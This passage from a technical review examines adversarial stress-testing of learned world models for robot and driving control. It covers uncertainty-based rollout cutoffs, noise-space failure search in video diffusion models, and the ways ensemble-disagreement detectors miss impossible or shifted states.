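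In general, the policy maximises the discounted sum of r − λu, while the adversary minimises the discounted sum of r + μu. If both use MOPO's reward, then μ = −λ, which rewards the adversary for uncertainty. Discouraging the adversary from seeking uncertainty requires a positive μ, and one side's gain then no longer equals the other's loss. The adversary in Seo and Bajcsy's car experiments had a penalty of this kind.

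The bonus does little harm if the aim is only a cautious policy. MOReL's predicted return already has an upper bound that depends on the real return in the unchanged environment, and the bound still holds if an adversary lowers the prediction further, though the resulting policy may be overly cautious. In a stress test, the bonus makes the results misleading, because the search will count the edge of the recorded data as a weakness of the policy.

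Ending the rollout at the last estimate can let a plan escape later pushes by leaving the familiar region early, because many adversarial methods use a value function that assumes no further pushes. Early endings also create more states that appear only at the end of a rollout, where training never corrects their values. Sims and colleagues observed policies that appeared to steer toward such states.

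### Letting uncertainty set the length

A cutoff that works early in training may not work later. MACURA, the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024), builds on MBPO and adjusts the cutoff automatically. It starts many rollouts from recorded states, measures the networks' disagreement after the first predicted step, and takes the 95th percentile as a baseline, since the model should be reliable that close to the data. The cutoff is the average baseline so far, multiplied by a factor ξ. Each rollout ends when its disagreement exceeds the cutoff, or after ten steps.

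On a simulated humanoid, the cutoff fell as training went on and the model improved. Two fixed cutoffs each made training unstable. Large values of ξ also made it unstable, through model exploitation, and the researchers were surprised that very small values did too. They suspect that strict limits narrow the policy's range of imagined data so much that the value function overfits. An adversary confined too tightly would probably cause the same problem.

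MACURA doesn't lower the policy's reward where the model is uncertain. The researchers argue that such a penalty can slow learning while the algorithm is still collecting data, because the policy avoids the places where new data would improve the model.

The theory compares an imagined rollout with a real one from the same starting state, and both stop as soon as either leaves the reliable region. The program has no access to the real rollout, so it checks only the imagined one, on the assumption that the two stay close. This assumption is much weaker with an adversary, because the adversary's pushes are meant to separate the two rollouts.

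Checking each step separately can also miss small errors that add up. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called Infoprop. Ordinary rollouts draw each next state from a randomly chosen network, so the networks' disagreement adds spurious randomness at every step. Infoprop combines the networks' predictions into one bell curve with mean μ̄ and variance σ̄², and measures the disagreement as a separate variance σ_Δ². It then draws a state ŝ in the ordinary way and corrects it. For a state with a single entry, the corrected state has

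$$\text{mean}=\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\qquad \text{variance}=(1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2,\qquad K=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2}$$

If the networks agree, K is 1 and the program keeps the drawn state. If their disagreement is as large as the predicted randomness, K is ½, so the program draws again with half the predicted variance, around a mean halfway between the drawn state and μ̄. Over many draws, the total variance is σ̄², the same as it would be without the disagreement.

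The variance of the corrected state shows how much information the model's errors have destroyed. Infoprop converts this variance to an entropy and ends the rollout when either a single step's entropy or the running total exceeds its limit. The limit for a single step is the 99th percentile of the entropies on recorded transitions. The limit for the total is 100 times the 1st percentile, which allows about 100 steps if all of them are among the most reliable, and fewer otherwise. The researchers used these settings on every task without further tuning.

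On the Hopper, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps that resembled the real data more closely than MBPO's 11-step rollouts did. Training was unstable on the humanoid, and the likely cause was again an overfitted value function.

A running total suits an adversary whose pushes accumulate, but Infoprop's total counts only the disagreement between networks. A push adds nothing to the total if it moves the rollout to an impossible state on which the networks agree. An adversary that picks the worst network at each step, like Foffano's, would lose most of its influence, because Infoprop removes the differences between networks that such an adversary relies on.

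A program can also keep uncertain steps but count them less. Some methods estimate a state's value from rollouts of several lengths and give less weight to the more uncertain estimates. If the weights are inversely proportional to the variance, an estimate with ten times the standard deviation gets one hundredth of the weight. An adversary then gains little from uncertain states, and the policy can still visit them with little loss.

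In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe uses on real robots and in safety filters. A small one-wheeled robot trained with Infoprop outperformed a conventional controller at racing after 11 minutes of real driving. The safety filters treat leaving the reliable region as a failure and become less strict as new data enlarges that region. All of this work represents states as lists of physical quantities. The overview describes uncertainty estimates for latent states as underexplored, so the methods may not carry over to video world models.

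### Planning against an adversary

Herremans and colleagues combine a cutoff with an adversary in their 2026 planner. At each step in the environment, it works as follows:

1. The planner samples many sequences of actions, starting from what the trained policy would do.
2. For each sequence, the learned model predicts the next state. The adversary moves that state towards a lower value, within a fixed radius, and the rollout continues from there.
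3. If the networks' predictions for a step differ by more than a threshold h, the rollout ends.
4. The planner scores each sequence and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. It repeats the search seven times, carries out the first action, and plans again from the next real state.

The score adds up the predicted rewards from the end of the rollout backwards:

$$V_k=r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma V_{k+1},\qquad V_N=V^\pi(s_N)$$

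N is the maximum depth and V^π is the value function learned in ordinary training. The equations include no penalty for a rollout that ends early, so the planner presumably uses V^π at the rollout's last state. This matches the second row of the invented example, where the adversary gains nothing from an unfamiliar state.

The adversary doesn't plan ahead. It lowers V^π at the current step without regard to the threshold, so it can push a rollout out of the familiar region even though that ends its own influence. The threshold limits the damage but doesn't direct the adversary towards real weaknesses. Adding a penalty for disagreement to the quantity the adversary minimises could do that, but it would require more computation.

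The check also comes one step late. The networks' disagreement depends on the state and action going into a prediction, so it tests a pushed state only when the model predicts the next state from it. As the equations stand, nothing checks the last push before the planner applies V^π.

Since V^π assumes calm conditions, the score is not a true worst case. With a depth of one, the calculation is a single step of a standard robust method. Greater depth makes the scores more pessimistic, but nothing guarantees that they approach the correct robust value.

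### The experiments

Herremans and colleagues trained ordinary MBPO policies on Reacher and the Hopper, with five random seeds for each. They then changed the Hopper's torso mass and friction, and the damping and gear ratio of Reacher's arm, and measured each policy's average return over 20 episodes. For the Hopper changes, they followed an earlier study to avoid choosing conditions that favoured the new method. They also tested two changes at once.

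The planner lost less performance than the unmodified policy under every change. A control version of the planner kept the threshold but removed the pushes, to test whether the adversary was responsible. In most cases this version added no robustness, so the pushes accounted for the gain. On Reacher, though, planning without pushes already helped considerably.

The central ablation, run only on Reacher, removed the threshold but kept the pushes. The planner then did worse than the unmodified policy. Reacher's rollouts are only five steps deep, so the harm occurred without a long chain of errors.

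Reacher's state may help explain this. It stores joint angles as cosines and sines and includes the position of the target, which stays still during an episode. An adversary that can change any entry can move the target or produce a cosine and sine that match no angle. The networks were never trained on a moving target, and moving it further from the fingertip lowers the value.

The ablation can't separate the adversary's effect from the planner's, since either can move the rollout away from the recordings. A fourth version, with neither pushes nor threshold, would show how much the planner alone hurts performance. If that version also performed worse than the unmodified policy, the threshold would mainly be correcting for the planner.

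### Settings and tuning

The researchers chose the settings by hand.

| Setting | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth N | 40 | 5 |
| Disagreement threshold h | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| Push size r, as listed | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Radius if r is squared | 0.0036 | 0.09 |
| Planning rounds per step | 7 | 7 |

In the paper, r is squared in the equations but not in the table of settings. For the Hopper, the two readings differ by a factor of about 17, so anyone reproducing the work would need to check the code to see which was used.

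To tune the limit, the researchers started with r at 0.01 and raised it until performance in the unchanged environment collapsed. They then lowered h to restore performance, raised r again, and continued until robustness stopped improving. The stricter threshold is meant to compensate for larger pushes, which take the model further from its data.

But a collapse can also happen when the pushes are plausible and so severe that the planner gives up too much speed. Lowering the threshold would then hide a legitimate disturbance. The procedure also needs repeated trials in the environment, including some under changed conditions to measure robustness. These are easy to run in a simulator but could be expensive or dangerous on a real robot. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of changed conditions for tuning, so the reported gains may be somewhat optimistic.

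On the Hopper, values of r from 0.045 to 0.075 gave similar robustness to changes in torso mass, and performance declined at 0.12. If the code squares r, raising it from 0.06 to 0.12 quadruples the radius, which makes the decline less surprising.

Greater depth helped the Hopper up to a point, but beyond 70 steps the model's accumulated errors grew rapidly, so the researchers chose 40 steps to leave a margin. Reacher was insensitive to depth, and five steps were always enough.

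The Hopper's threshold of 5.0 looks loose. If the networks' disagreement is in the same units as the state, two networks could differ by almost 5 radians per second on a joint's speed without ending the rollout. That is more than 80 times the push size, even on the larger reading of that size. The threshold may rarely have taken effect on the Hopper, and there is no ablation there, so the evidence that it is necessary comes from one simple arm. The automatic cutoffs in MOReL, MACURA and Infoprop would be natural replacements for the hand-set threshold, although they were designed for rollouts without an adversary.

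Planning at every step also takes time. On four types of graphics processor, it took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds per step for Reacher, close to the 0.02 seconds between actions. For Hopper, it took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, but actions are 0.008 seconds apart, so even the fastest hardware was about eleven times too slow for real-time control. The Hopper timings used a planning depth of 20, half the depth in the listed settings.

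## Steering generative models toward failures that could happen

When an adversary changes a predicted state, the designer has to check afterwards whether the result could exist. Some video world models make it possible to avoid part of this work. Many are diffusion models, which turn an array of random numbers into a video over a series of denoising steps. If the recent camera images and the robot's planned actions are fixed, the video depends only on this starting noise. One noise array might lead to a bag of coffee beans landing cleanly, and another to the beans spilling. An adversary that chooses the noise is choosing among outcomes the model could have produced by chance.

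StressDream, the stress-testing method by Seo and colleagues, limits the adversary in the space of noise because the designer knows exactly how ordinary noise is distributed, while nobody can write down the set of plausible camera images. Each entry of the noise is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

### The search for a bad outcome

StressDream looks for the plan whose worst outcome is least bad:

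$$\mathbf a^*=\arg\min_{\mathbf a}\ \max_{\epsilon}\ C\big(f_\theta(\epsilon,\mathbf o^{\text{hist}},\mathbf a)\big)$$

Here f_θ is the video model, ε is the starting noise, o^hist is the recent camera footage and **a** is a sequence of actions. C is high when the video shows the failure. This is the robust objective with the signs reversed, because C measures harm and J measured return.

To compute C, the program shows the video to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. It asks, for example, whether coffee beans have spilled on the table, and requests a one-word answer. The score is

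$$C^{\text{sem}}=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$$

A video that gets a 2% probability of "yes" scores −3.9, and one that gets 90% scores 2.2. The score changes smoothly with the pixels, so the program can calculate which small changes to the video would raise it.

The vision-language model replaces the value function used in the earlier methods. This avoids relying on untrained values at the end of short rollouts, but an engineer has to name the failure in advance, and the search looks only for that failure. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the score sometimes rises without any meaningful change in the video, so they judged their driving videos with separate evaluators not used in the search. They found general-purpose vision-language models unreliable on driving scenes and used one trained further on driving videos. For a robot arm, the scores were much poorer when the model saw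 only one of the three camera views.

### A shortcut through the denoising steps

The program needs to know how changing the noise would change the score. The exact answer comes from the chain rule, which multiplies together one matrix for each denoising step:

$$\nabla_\epsilon C=\Big[\prod_{\tau=T}^{1}\frac{\partial d^{\tau}}{\partial \mathbf x^{\tau}}\Big]^{\top}\nabla_{\mathbf o}C\ \approx\ \beta\,\nabla_{\mathbf o}C$$

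The matrix for step τ describes how the output of that step, d^τ, changes with its input, x^τ. The exact calculation has to go back through all 50 steps, which was impractical for the driving model even on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

StressDream instead treats every matrix as a multiple of the identity. This assumes that each entry of a step's output depends only on the matching entry of its input, and that this dependence is equally strong for every entry. Multiplying by the whole product then reduces to multiplying by a single number, β. The program computes the change to the finished video that would raise the score, scales it by β, and adds it to the noise.

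This is a drastic simplification, although earlier work had found the matrices to be roughly diagonal. On the robot-arm model, where the researchers could compute both versions, the shortcut raised the score but the exact gradient did not. They suspect that the exact gradient faded or picked up rounding errors over the 50 steps. The shortcut works in practice, but the comparison can't show how close it comes to the true gradient, since the exact calculation was apparently unreliable.

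One round of the search goes as follows:

1. The video model generates a video from the current noise.
2. The vision-language model scores it, and the program keeps the video if its score is the highest so far.
3. The program combines the gradient of the score with the gradient of the plausibility terms described below, caps the result, and moves the noise in that direction.
4. If the length of the noise array is now more than 3 away from its normal value, the program rescales the array.

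The robot-arm experiments used 10 rounds and the driving experiments 20. A driving search took about 30 minutes, since generating one video takes a minute or two.

As the algorithm is written, step 3 moves the noise by at most 1, so 20 rounds move it by at most 20. Two independently drawn noise arrays for the driving model are about 1,360 apart. The search therefore explores only a small neighbourhood of one random starting point, and finding no failure there is weak evidence that a plan is safe. The robot-arm model builds longer videos in five-frame segments, and StressDream optimises the noise for each segment in turn. Like the adversary in Herremans and colleagues' planner, it can't select a harmless-looking first segment to set up a failure in the next.

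### Where ordinary noise lies

The driving model predicts 25 frames and compresses each to 4 × 72 × 128 numbers, so its noise array has 921,600 entries. The square of each entry averages 1, which makes the sum of the squares about 921,600 and the length of the array about √921,600 = 960. The length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 across draws, so nearly all noise arrays lie in a thin shell about 960 from zero.

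The all-zeros array is far from this shell, yet it has the highest probability density, about 10^200,000 times that of an ordinary draw. A biased coin is a simpler example. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. That sequence will almost certainly never occur, because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads, and together they account for nearly all the probability.

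The region where nearly all draws land is called the typical set. For D entries and a small tolerance δ, it contains every noise array ε for which

$$\Big|-\tfrac1D\log p(\epsilon)-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e)\Big|\le\delta$$

The first quantity is the average surprise per entry, and the second is its expected value, about 1.42. An ordinary draw gives a value very close to 1.42, while the array of zeros gives 0.92. For this bell curve, the condition amounts to requiring a Euclidean length near √D.

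Penalising low density would pull the noise towards the array of zeros and out of the shell. The denoising network was trained on noise from the shell and is unreliable elsewhere. In one example from Seo and colleagues, people in a video generated from atypical noise became blurry or turned into vehicles.

### Three tests for the noise

A normal length isn't enough, because an array can have the right length and still look nothing like noise. StressDream therefore penalises three kinds of departure:

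$$C^{\text{pla}}=-\lambda_1\big(\lVert\epsilon\rVert-\sqrt D\big)^2-\frac{\lambda_2}{k}\big\lVert\widehat\Sigma-I_k\big\rVert_F^2-\frac{\lambda_3}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat p_b-\bar p)^2$$

The first term measures how far the length is from √D.

The second term is meant to check that the entries are independent. The program shuffles the entries and cuts them into blocks of k. For every pair of positions in a block, it multiplies the two entries and averages the product over all the blocks, which gives the matrix Σ̂. In ordinary noise, the square of an entry averages 1 and the product of two different entries averages 0, so Σ̂ is close to the identity matrix I_k. The term is the sum of the squared differences between Σ̂ and I_k.

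The third term measures how much the noise's power varies across its spectrum. A Fourier transform splits each slice of the noise into patterns from coarse to fine, and the program sorts these into B bands. It then computes the average power p̂_b in each band and how much these averages vary around their mean p̄. In ordinary noise, p̂_b is about the same in every band.

Some invented arrays for the driving model show what each term adds.

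| Noise array | Length | Independence | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | passes | passes | passes |
| Ordinary noise made 1% stronger | fails | passes | passes |
| One entry of 960, all others zero | passes | fails | passes |
| Ordinary noise rearranged so that high values gather on one side of the picture | passes | passes | fails |

Making the noise 1% stronger increases its length by 9.6, almost 14 standard deviations, but barely affects the other two terms. The noise vector with a single large entry has the right length and a perfectly flat spectrum, but its independence penalty before weighting is 191 with the driving model's blocks of 192 entries, compared with about 0.04 for ordinary noise.

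The last row shows a limit of the second term, which Seo and colleagues describe as a guard against local correlations. Shuffling destroys the information about which entries were neighbours, so the penalty, averaged over many shuffles, depends only on which values occur. Only the spectrum term can penalize patterns in how those values are arranged.

Noise can also pass all three tests without being ordinary Gaussian noise. An array of random 1s and −1s has the right length, entries that behave as if independent, and a flat spectrum, but sampling from a bell curve would never produce it. The search starts from genuine Gaussian noise and stays close to it, which probably gives as much protection as the tests do.

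### A car with known dynamics

To find out whether StressDream invents failures, the researchers used a simulated system in which they could calculate what was possible. A car drives at one metre per second and has to avoid a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. In each 0.05-second step, there is a 20% chance that its steering is reversed. The researchers trained a small video model on 4,000 random trajectories and tested it on 5,000 random combinations of a starting position and a sequence of steering commands. A network that estimates the distance from the circle replaced the vision-language model.

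A failure counted as possible in a test case if the car entered the circle at least once in 10,000 runs of the true dynamics. StressDream then had ten rounds to find a failure in the video model. It caught most of the cases where failure was possible and raised few false alarms. Without the plausibility terms, it reported failures in many safe cases. Ordinary sampling rarely raised false alarms but often missed possible failures, even with ten samples per case.

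The researchers also scored how unlike the training data the generated states were. A higher score means less familiar.

| Method | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 167.1 |
| StressDream | 171.7 |
| StressDream without the spectrum term | 172.2 |
| StressDream without the independence term | 187.3 |
| StressDream without the length term | 206.1 |
| StressDream without all three | 696.6 |
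| Classifier guidance | 194.5 |

Classifier guidance, a common alternative, pushes the video towards the failure during denoising without changing the starting noise. Its starting noise was therefore ordinary, but its videos were less ordinary, and it produced many false alarms. Limiting the starting noise helps only if the adversary can't intervene during denoising.

The spectrum term made almost no difference here. It may matter more for the driving model, whose noise has 900 times as many entries and forms much larger pictures. The score is based on density, so it has the weakness described above, and an oddly featureless state could score as familiar. The false alarms are stronger evidence because they come from a comparison with the true dynamics.

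Even that comparison is slightly biased against the adversary, because some of the false alarms may have been failures that were possible but extremely rare. A failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 runs. If the car crashes only when its steering reverses on ten particular steps in a row, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, and the researchers would almost certainly have labelled the case as safe.

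The team also ran the search in reverse, looking for the safest outcome. The predicted safety exceeded what the real car could achieve only when the search left out the plausibility terms. The terms evidently limit excessive optimism as well as excessive pessimism in the predictions, so they would also suit a planner that searches for good outcomes.

### Robot arms

The main experiments used Ctrl-World, a model that predicts the views from three cameras around a robot arm. They covered six tasks, including stacking blocks, pouring coffee beans and lifting a knife out from under a spoon. Seo and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 150 trajectories per task, including both successes and failures.

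They then took 100 recorded attempts that had failed and gave the model only the first images and the robot's actions. People watched the resulting videos and judged whether the task failed. This is the test mentioned earlier, in which the share of failures caught rose from 54% to 94%. The ordinary videos too often showed the task succeeding.

A method that predicted failure every time would score 100% on this test, so false alarms matter too. StressDream predicted failure for some attempts that had succeeded. The researchers argue that these aren't necessarily errors, because a risky attempt can succeed by luck, and they say many of the flagged attempts looked risky. This is a fair point, but it means that only the car experiment can measure how often StressDream invents a failure.

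In a more practical test, the researchers used StressDream to improve π0.5, a policy built as a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They collected 40 successful demonstrations per task and used StressDream to look for a failure in each. Demonstrations for which it found no failure kept a training weight of 1, and the others got a weight of 0.1. The program applied the weights both when choosing demonstrations to train on and when computing the error, so a flagged demonstration had about a hundredth of the normal influence.

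This policy succeeded in 71% of real attempts, compared with 39% for one trained on all the demonstrations equally. It did better on every task, with 20 attempts at each. The gain is large, and errors in the video model couldn't inflate it because the attempts were made on a real robot. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the adversary's contribution. A third policy, trained with weights from unsteered videos, would show how much of the gain came from the search for failures and how much from discarding demonstrations that the model predicted would fail even without steering.

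### A model that never saw a collision

The driving experiments used Vista, a model that predicts 2.5 seconds of video from a car's front camera. After Vista was trained further on data that included collisions, StressDream steered it towards pedestrians crossing, cars merging and crashes more successfully than random sampling with the same budget. Removing the plausibility terms reduced the videos' quality and made them less faithful to the requested event. In one scene, the adversary had to shorten the distance to the car ahead. With the terms, that car stayed still while the camera's car kept moving, but without them it distorted as it slid backwards.

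Seo and colleagues then tried to steer the original version of Vista, which had not been trained on collisions, into generating a crash, but failed. Its steered videos matched the description of a collision less well than random videos from the version trained on collisions. In one example, the other car disappeared when the two cars were about to hit each other.

The researchers present this as evidence that StressDream doesn't force a model to show events it doesn't support. That is true, but "plausible" here means only that the model might have generated the video anyway. Keeping the noise ordinary keeps the video within that range, which rules out some real hazards and lets in some impossible events. The model could produce a disappearing car but not a collision, even though only the collision is physically possible. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of plausibility is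 limited to what the model supports.

The limitation arises because the adversary acts on the noise, which covers only the randomness that the model represents as part of the world. StressDream also has no way to detect what the model failed to learn, such as measuring disagreement between networks.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) found that corrupting a world model's prediction in no particular direction was easy, but a detector separated the corrupted predictions from normal ones perfectly. Steering the prediction to one chosen, natural-looking future had little effect. This is because almost any wrong direction leads away from the futures the model has learned, whereas a targeted attack has to reach a specific one of them. StressDream's successes fit this explanation if its targets were already among the outcomes the model could plausibly generate, as spills were for an open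 bag of coffee beans. It failed to produce a spill from a closed bag.

### Charging for divergence

The noise tests don't depend on how rare an outcome is. If one ordinary noise array in a million leads to a crash, that array will usually pass all three tests as easily as any other. StressDream can therefore find a failure that is possible under the model, but it doesn't give the probability of that failure.

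A penalty on divergence takes rarity into account. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, use one to create dangerous traffic for testing self-driving software. Their generator is a diffusion model that produces the paths of the surrounding vehicles, and they leave its weights unchanged. The adversary adds a push u to the generator's own direction of movement throughout denoising. The total divergence from normal traffic is then

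$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb E_{p_u}\Big[\int_0^T\tfrac12\,\big\lVert g(t)^{-1}u_t\big\rVert^2\,dt\Big]$$

where p₀ is the distribution of paths without the push, p_u is the distribution with it, and g(t) is the amount of randomness the generator adds at time t. This extends the earlier formula for a shifted bell curve, m²/(2σ²), to many small shifts in a row. A push is cheap when the generator is adding a lot of randomness and expensive when it is adding little.

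If normal traffic leads to a crash with probability P, the smallest divergence that makes the crash certain is −log P. This is 4.6 for a 1 in 100 crash and 13.8 for a 1 in a million crash.

The practical method follows this theory loosely. Guo and colleagues calculate each push from two gradients, one that favours a collision and one that favours obeying physics and traffic rules:

$$u=-g^2\big(\nabla V_{\text{feas}}+\eta\,M\,\nabla V_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

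V_adv is low when the vehicles are heading for a crash, and V_feas is low when their movement is feasible. M limits the adversarial part to a few vehicles. The program selects these by how often they nearly collide with others in an ordinary run, and a small language model rejects candidates such as parked cars that aren't in the way. The strength η is a setting, and the program neither computes nor caps the divergence. An optional step, called anchoring, also shifts the half-finished paths towards a planned collision course, and the divergence formula doesn't include that shift.

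They tested the parts on driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset. The realism score compares the vehicles' movements with real traffic, and higher is better.

| Gradients used | Collisions | Runs with a vehicle off the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility only | 3.6% | 0.19% | 0.765 |
| Collision only | 87.9% | 1.44% | 0.729 |
| Both | 51.4% | 0.10% | 0.746 |
| Both, with anchoring | 57.1% | 0.31% | 0.785 |

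Dropping the feasibility gradient produced many more collisions and made vehicles leave the road 14 times as often. This matches the car experiment, where an adversary without plausibility terms produced more failures and more of them were false. But Guo and colleagues had no true dynamics to compare with, so they couldn't count how many of the extra collisions were impossible. The realism score fell by only 0.017, but it summarises movement across many vehicles, so a few impossible manoeuvres could easily go unnoticed.

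In the main comparison with earlier methods, the full system caused collisions in 60% of runs. The closest competitor, STRIVE, caused them in 51%, but it had a lower realism score (0.61, against 0.74 for the full system) and vehicles went off the road more often (3.3% of runs, against 0.14%). CTG, a diffusion method, had the best realism score, 0.80, but caused collisions in only 1.2% of runs.

Further training on the collisions also reduced a rule-based driving policy's failures by 30% to 37.5% in scenes not used for tuning. The tests used the same adversary and traffic generator as the training, so part of the improvement may be adaptation to patterns specific to that generator.

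## When the detector is wrong

A detector can accept a state that the real environment could never reach, such as a Hopper with its foot below the floor. The adversary can then find failures that could not happen in the real environment. A detector can also reject a state that is real but rare, such as a Hopper landing on ice. If the program keeps the adversary away from rejected states, the policy never trains on these rare states and is underprepared for them, but if the program counts them as failures, the policy learns to avoid them and becomes overcautious.

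### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Much of the evidence for limits based on ensemble disagreement comes from models that predict a list of physical quantities. When a rollout in such a model leaves the data, the predictions usually become unstable and the networks disagree increasingly. *Biased Dreams* tested whether this also holds for the recurrent state space model in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from camera images. This model corrects its latent state with each new image while the agent is operating, but in an imagined rollout it has no images and relies on its own predictions.

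The researchers trained the model five times, for a million steps each, on each of four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move. Five additional networks learned to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty score. For each run, the researchers picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, then generated ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each. To measure the true error, they decoded each latent state into body positions and replayed the same actions in the simulator. Each point on the curves averages 500 samples.

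The error in body positions grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but the disagreement didn't. It stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, and in those from unfamiliar states it started high and quickly fell to the same low level. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had chosen the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement. But that doesn't explain why the disagreement then stayed low as the error grew.

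The researchers attribute this to an "attractor" effect, in which the model pulls rollouts back towards latent states that were common in training. In their plots, a rollout that started in an unfamiliar state merged with the paths of ordinary rollouts, whereas a rollout from a model of physical quantities was unstable. They describe these plots as qualitative observations, not definitive findings. They also found that imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward, perhaps because the familiar paths come from a well-trained policy and so tend to have high rewards.

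This behaviour defeats a limit based on disagreement. Suppose an adversary pushes an imagined Hopper into an impossible crouch with a push just small enough to stay under the cutoff. The later states look more and more familiar, although they no longer match anything that could happen next. A cutoff on each step accepts the steps with the largest errors, and a running total of disagreement grows slowly while the error grows fast. The drift can also hide real failures. If the push would make a real Hopper fall, the model may return it to a normal stride, and the adversary will try something else.

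In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam found a related problem in a single training run of the same type of model in a driving simulator. They trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from the latent state. Its AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.85 on states corrected with images but fell to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. Ensemble disagreement had an AUC of 0.52 on the same task, so it gave no warning that the obstacle was fading from the prediction.

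Not every world model has an attractor. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) studied DINO-WM, which predicts image features, on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Disagreement among three networks rose steadily on all the rollouts over 50 imagined steps, but it became much less useful for telling which rollouts were wrong. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's position fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 after 15 steps.

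### Familiar states under changed physics

Disagreement can also stay low despite an error on the first step. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. They tested UNISafe, which treats a state as a failure if disagreement exceeds a calibrated cutoff. The disagreement score barely changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the cutoff until the car hit an obstacle. When mapped across positions and headings, the score was not noticeably different inside and outside the zone. The networks had all learned the old speed from the same recordings, so they made the same wrong prediction.

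A filter called ACoFi failed in the same test. It becomes more cautious when the value function's estimate is higher than the target used to train it. The gap between estimate and target stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the same wrong model produced both numbers.

Khan and Šiljak measured the effect by changing the block-pushing task partway through 200 rollouts and comparing each with an unchanged copy. The table gives each quantity relative to its value in the unchanged copy. Observed prediction error is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the next image.

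| Change | Error in the block's position | Observed prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | no real change | – | 1.13 |

Disagreement rose most for the one change that didn't affect the physics. When used as an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate, disagreement flagged only 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor.

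Khan and Šiljak explain that ensemble disagreement reflects how unusual the model's inputs are, while a slippery floor changes what follows from ordinary inputs. The floor affects the inputs only through the block's motion from frame to frame. To test whether the model used that motion, they replaced the past frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, the publicly released model's error fell by 2.5%, so it had not been relying on the motion. They argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help if none of its networks use the relevant information. The study covers one task, and its three networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model, but the frame test doesn't depend on those networks.

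A detector that doesn't react to changed friction lets a confined adversary simulate a slippery floor, which is a disturbance the designer probably wants. But it also lets the adversary simulate friction that no real floor could have, as long as each state looks ordinary.

### How a search finds the detector's mistakes

An adversary can exploit a single impossible state that the detector misses, even when the detector's average accuracy is high. Suppose the adversary can choose among 10,000 pushes, of which 1,000 lead to impossible states, and the detector judges 95% of each kind correctly. The detector then accepts 8,550 possible states and 50 impossible ones, so 99.4% of the accepted states are possible. But the adversary will still pick an impossible state if one of those 50 does more damage than any possible state.

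Searching longer makes this more likely. If a detector misses a fraction m of impossible states, and the adversary tries n of them independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-m)^n$$

With m = 0.001, this is 63% after 1,000 tries and 99.3% after 5,000.

Tian and colleagues observed this kind of selection in the planner whose plans got worse as it searched longer. They executed 50 candidate plans from a single round of the search and compared the predicted costs with the real ones. In round 10, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real. By round 20, only 44% was, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors. Almost all the failed plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real images are. The problem occurred with more than one planner. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner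 they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

They also tried penalising disagreement among five networks. This raised success on the two-room task to 61%, well short of what their check on the actions achieved. The underlying fault was in the recordings, where the stored positions changed only half as much as the images showed. If all five networks learned from the same faulty positions, they would have shared much of the error, and their disagreement would not have revealed it.

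A search can also leave the states where the detector works best. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured how well disagreement between five networks ranked their prediction errors. The rank correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a trained policy and 0.027 when they were random. Adding a score for distance from the training data improved the ranking overall for these networks but made it slightly worse for two other types of world model, so a detector tuned on one model may not transfer to another.

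If the designer adds the detector's score to the adversary's objective as a penalty, the adversary searches for low scores as well as low returns. It will move towards both familiar states and unfamiliar ones that the detector wrongly scores as familiar.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* tested an attacker that tried to corrupt a world model's predictions while also passing a detector for unnatural ones. In simulations of four tasks, the more weight the attacker gave to passing, the less corruption remained, and the predictions that passed most easily were close to normal. The paper concludes that an attacker can't achieve both goals, because corrupting a prediction means moving it away from natural futures. But at an intermediate setting, the detector no longer worked and a substantial share of the corruption remained.

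That study measured corruption by how much the whole prediction changed, but an adversary can lower the return by changing only the part that affects it. Vakalis found that this part can be badly wrong even when the prediction looks right overall. In three training runs of a world model for a simulated cheetah, the predicted effect of an action on the latent state pointed in roughly the right direction, but the component that determined the torso's speed was at nearly a right angle to the true effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. No adversary was involved. A second type of model didn't show the same severe error. A detector that scores the state as a whole could easily accept such a prediction.

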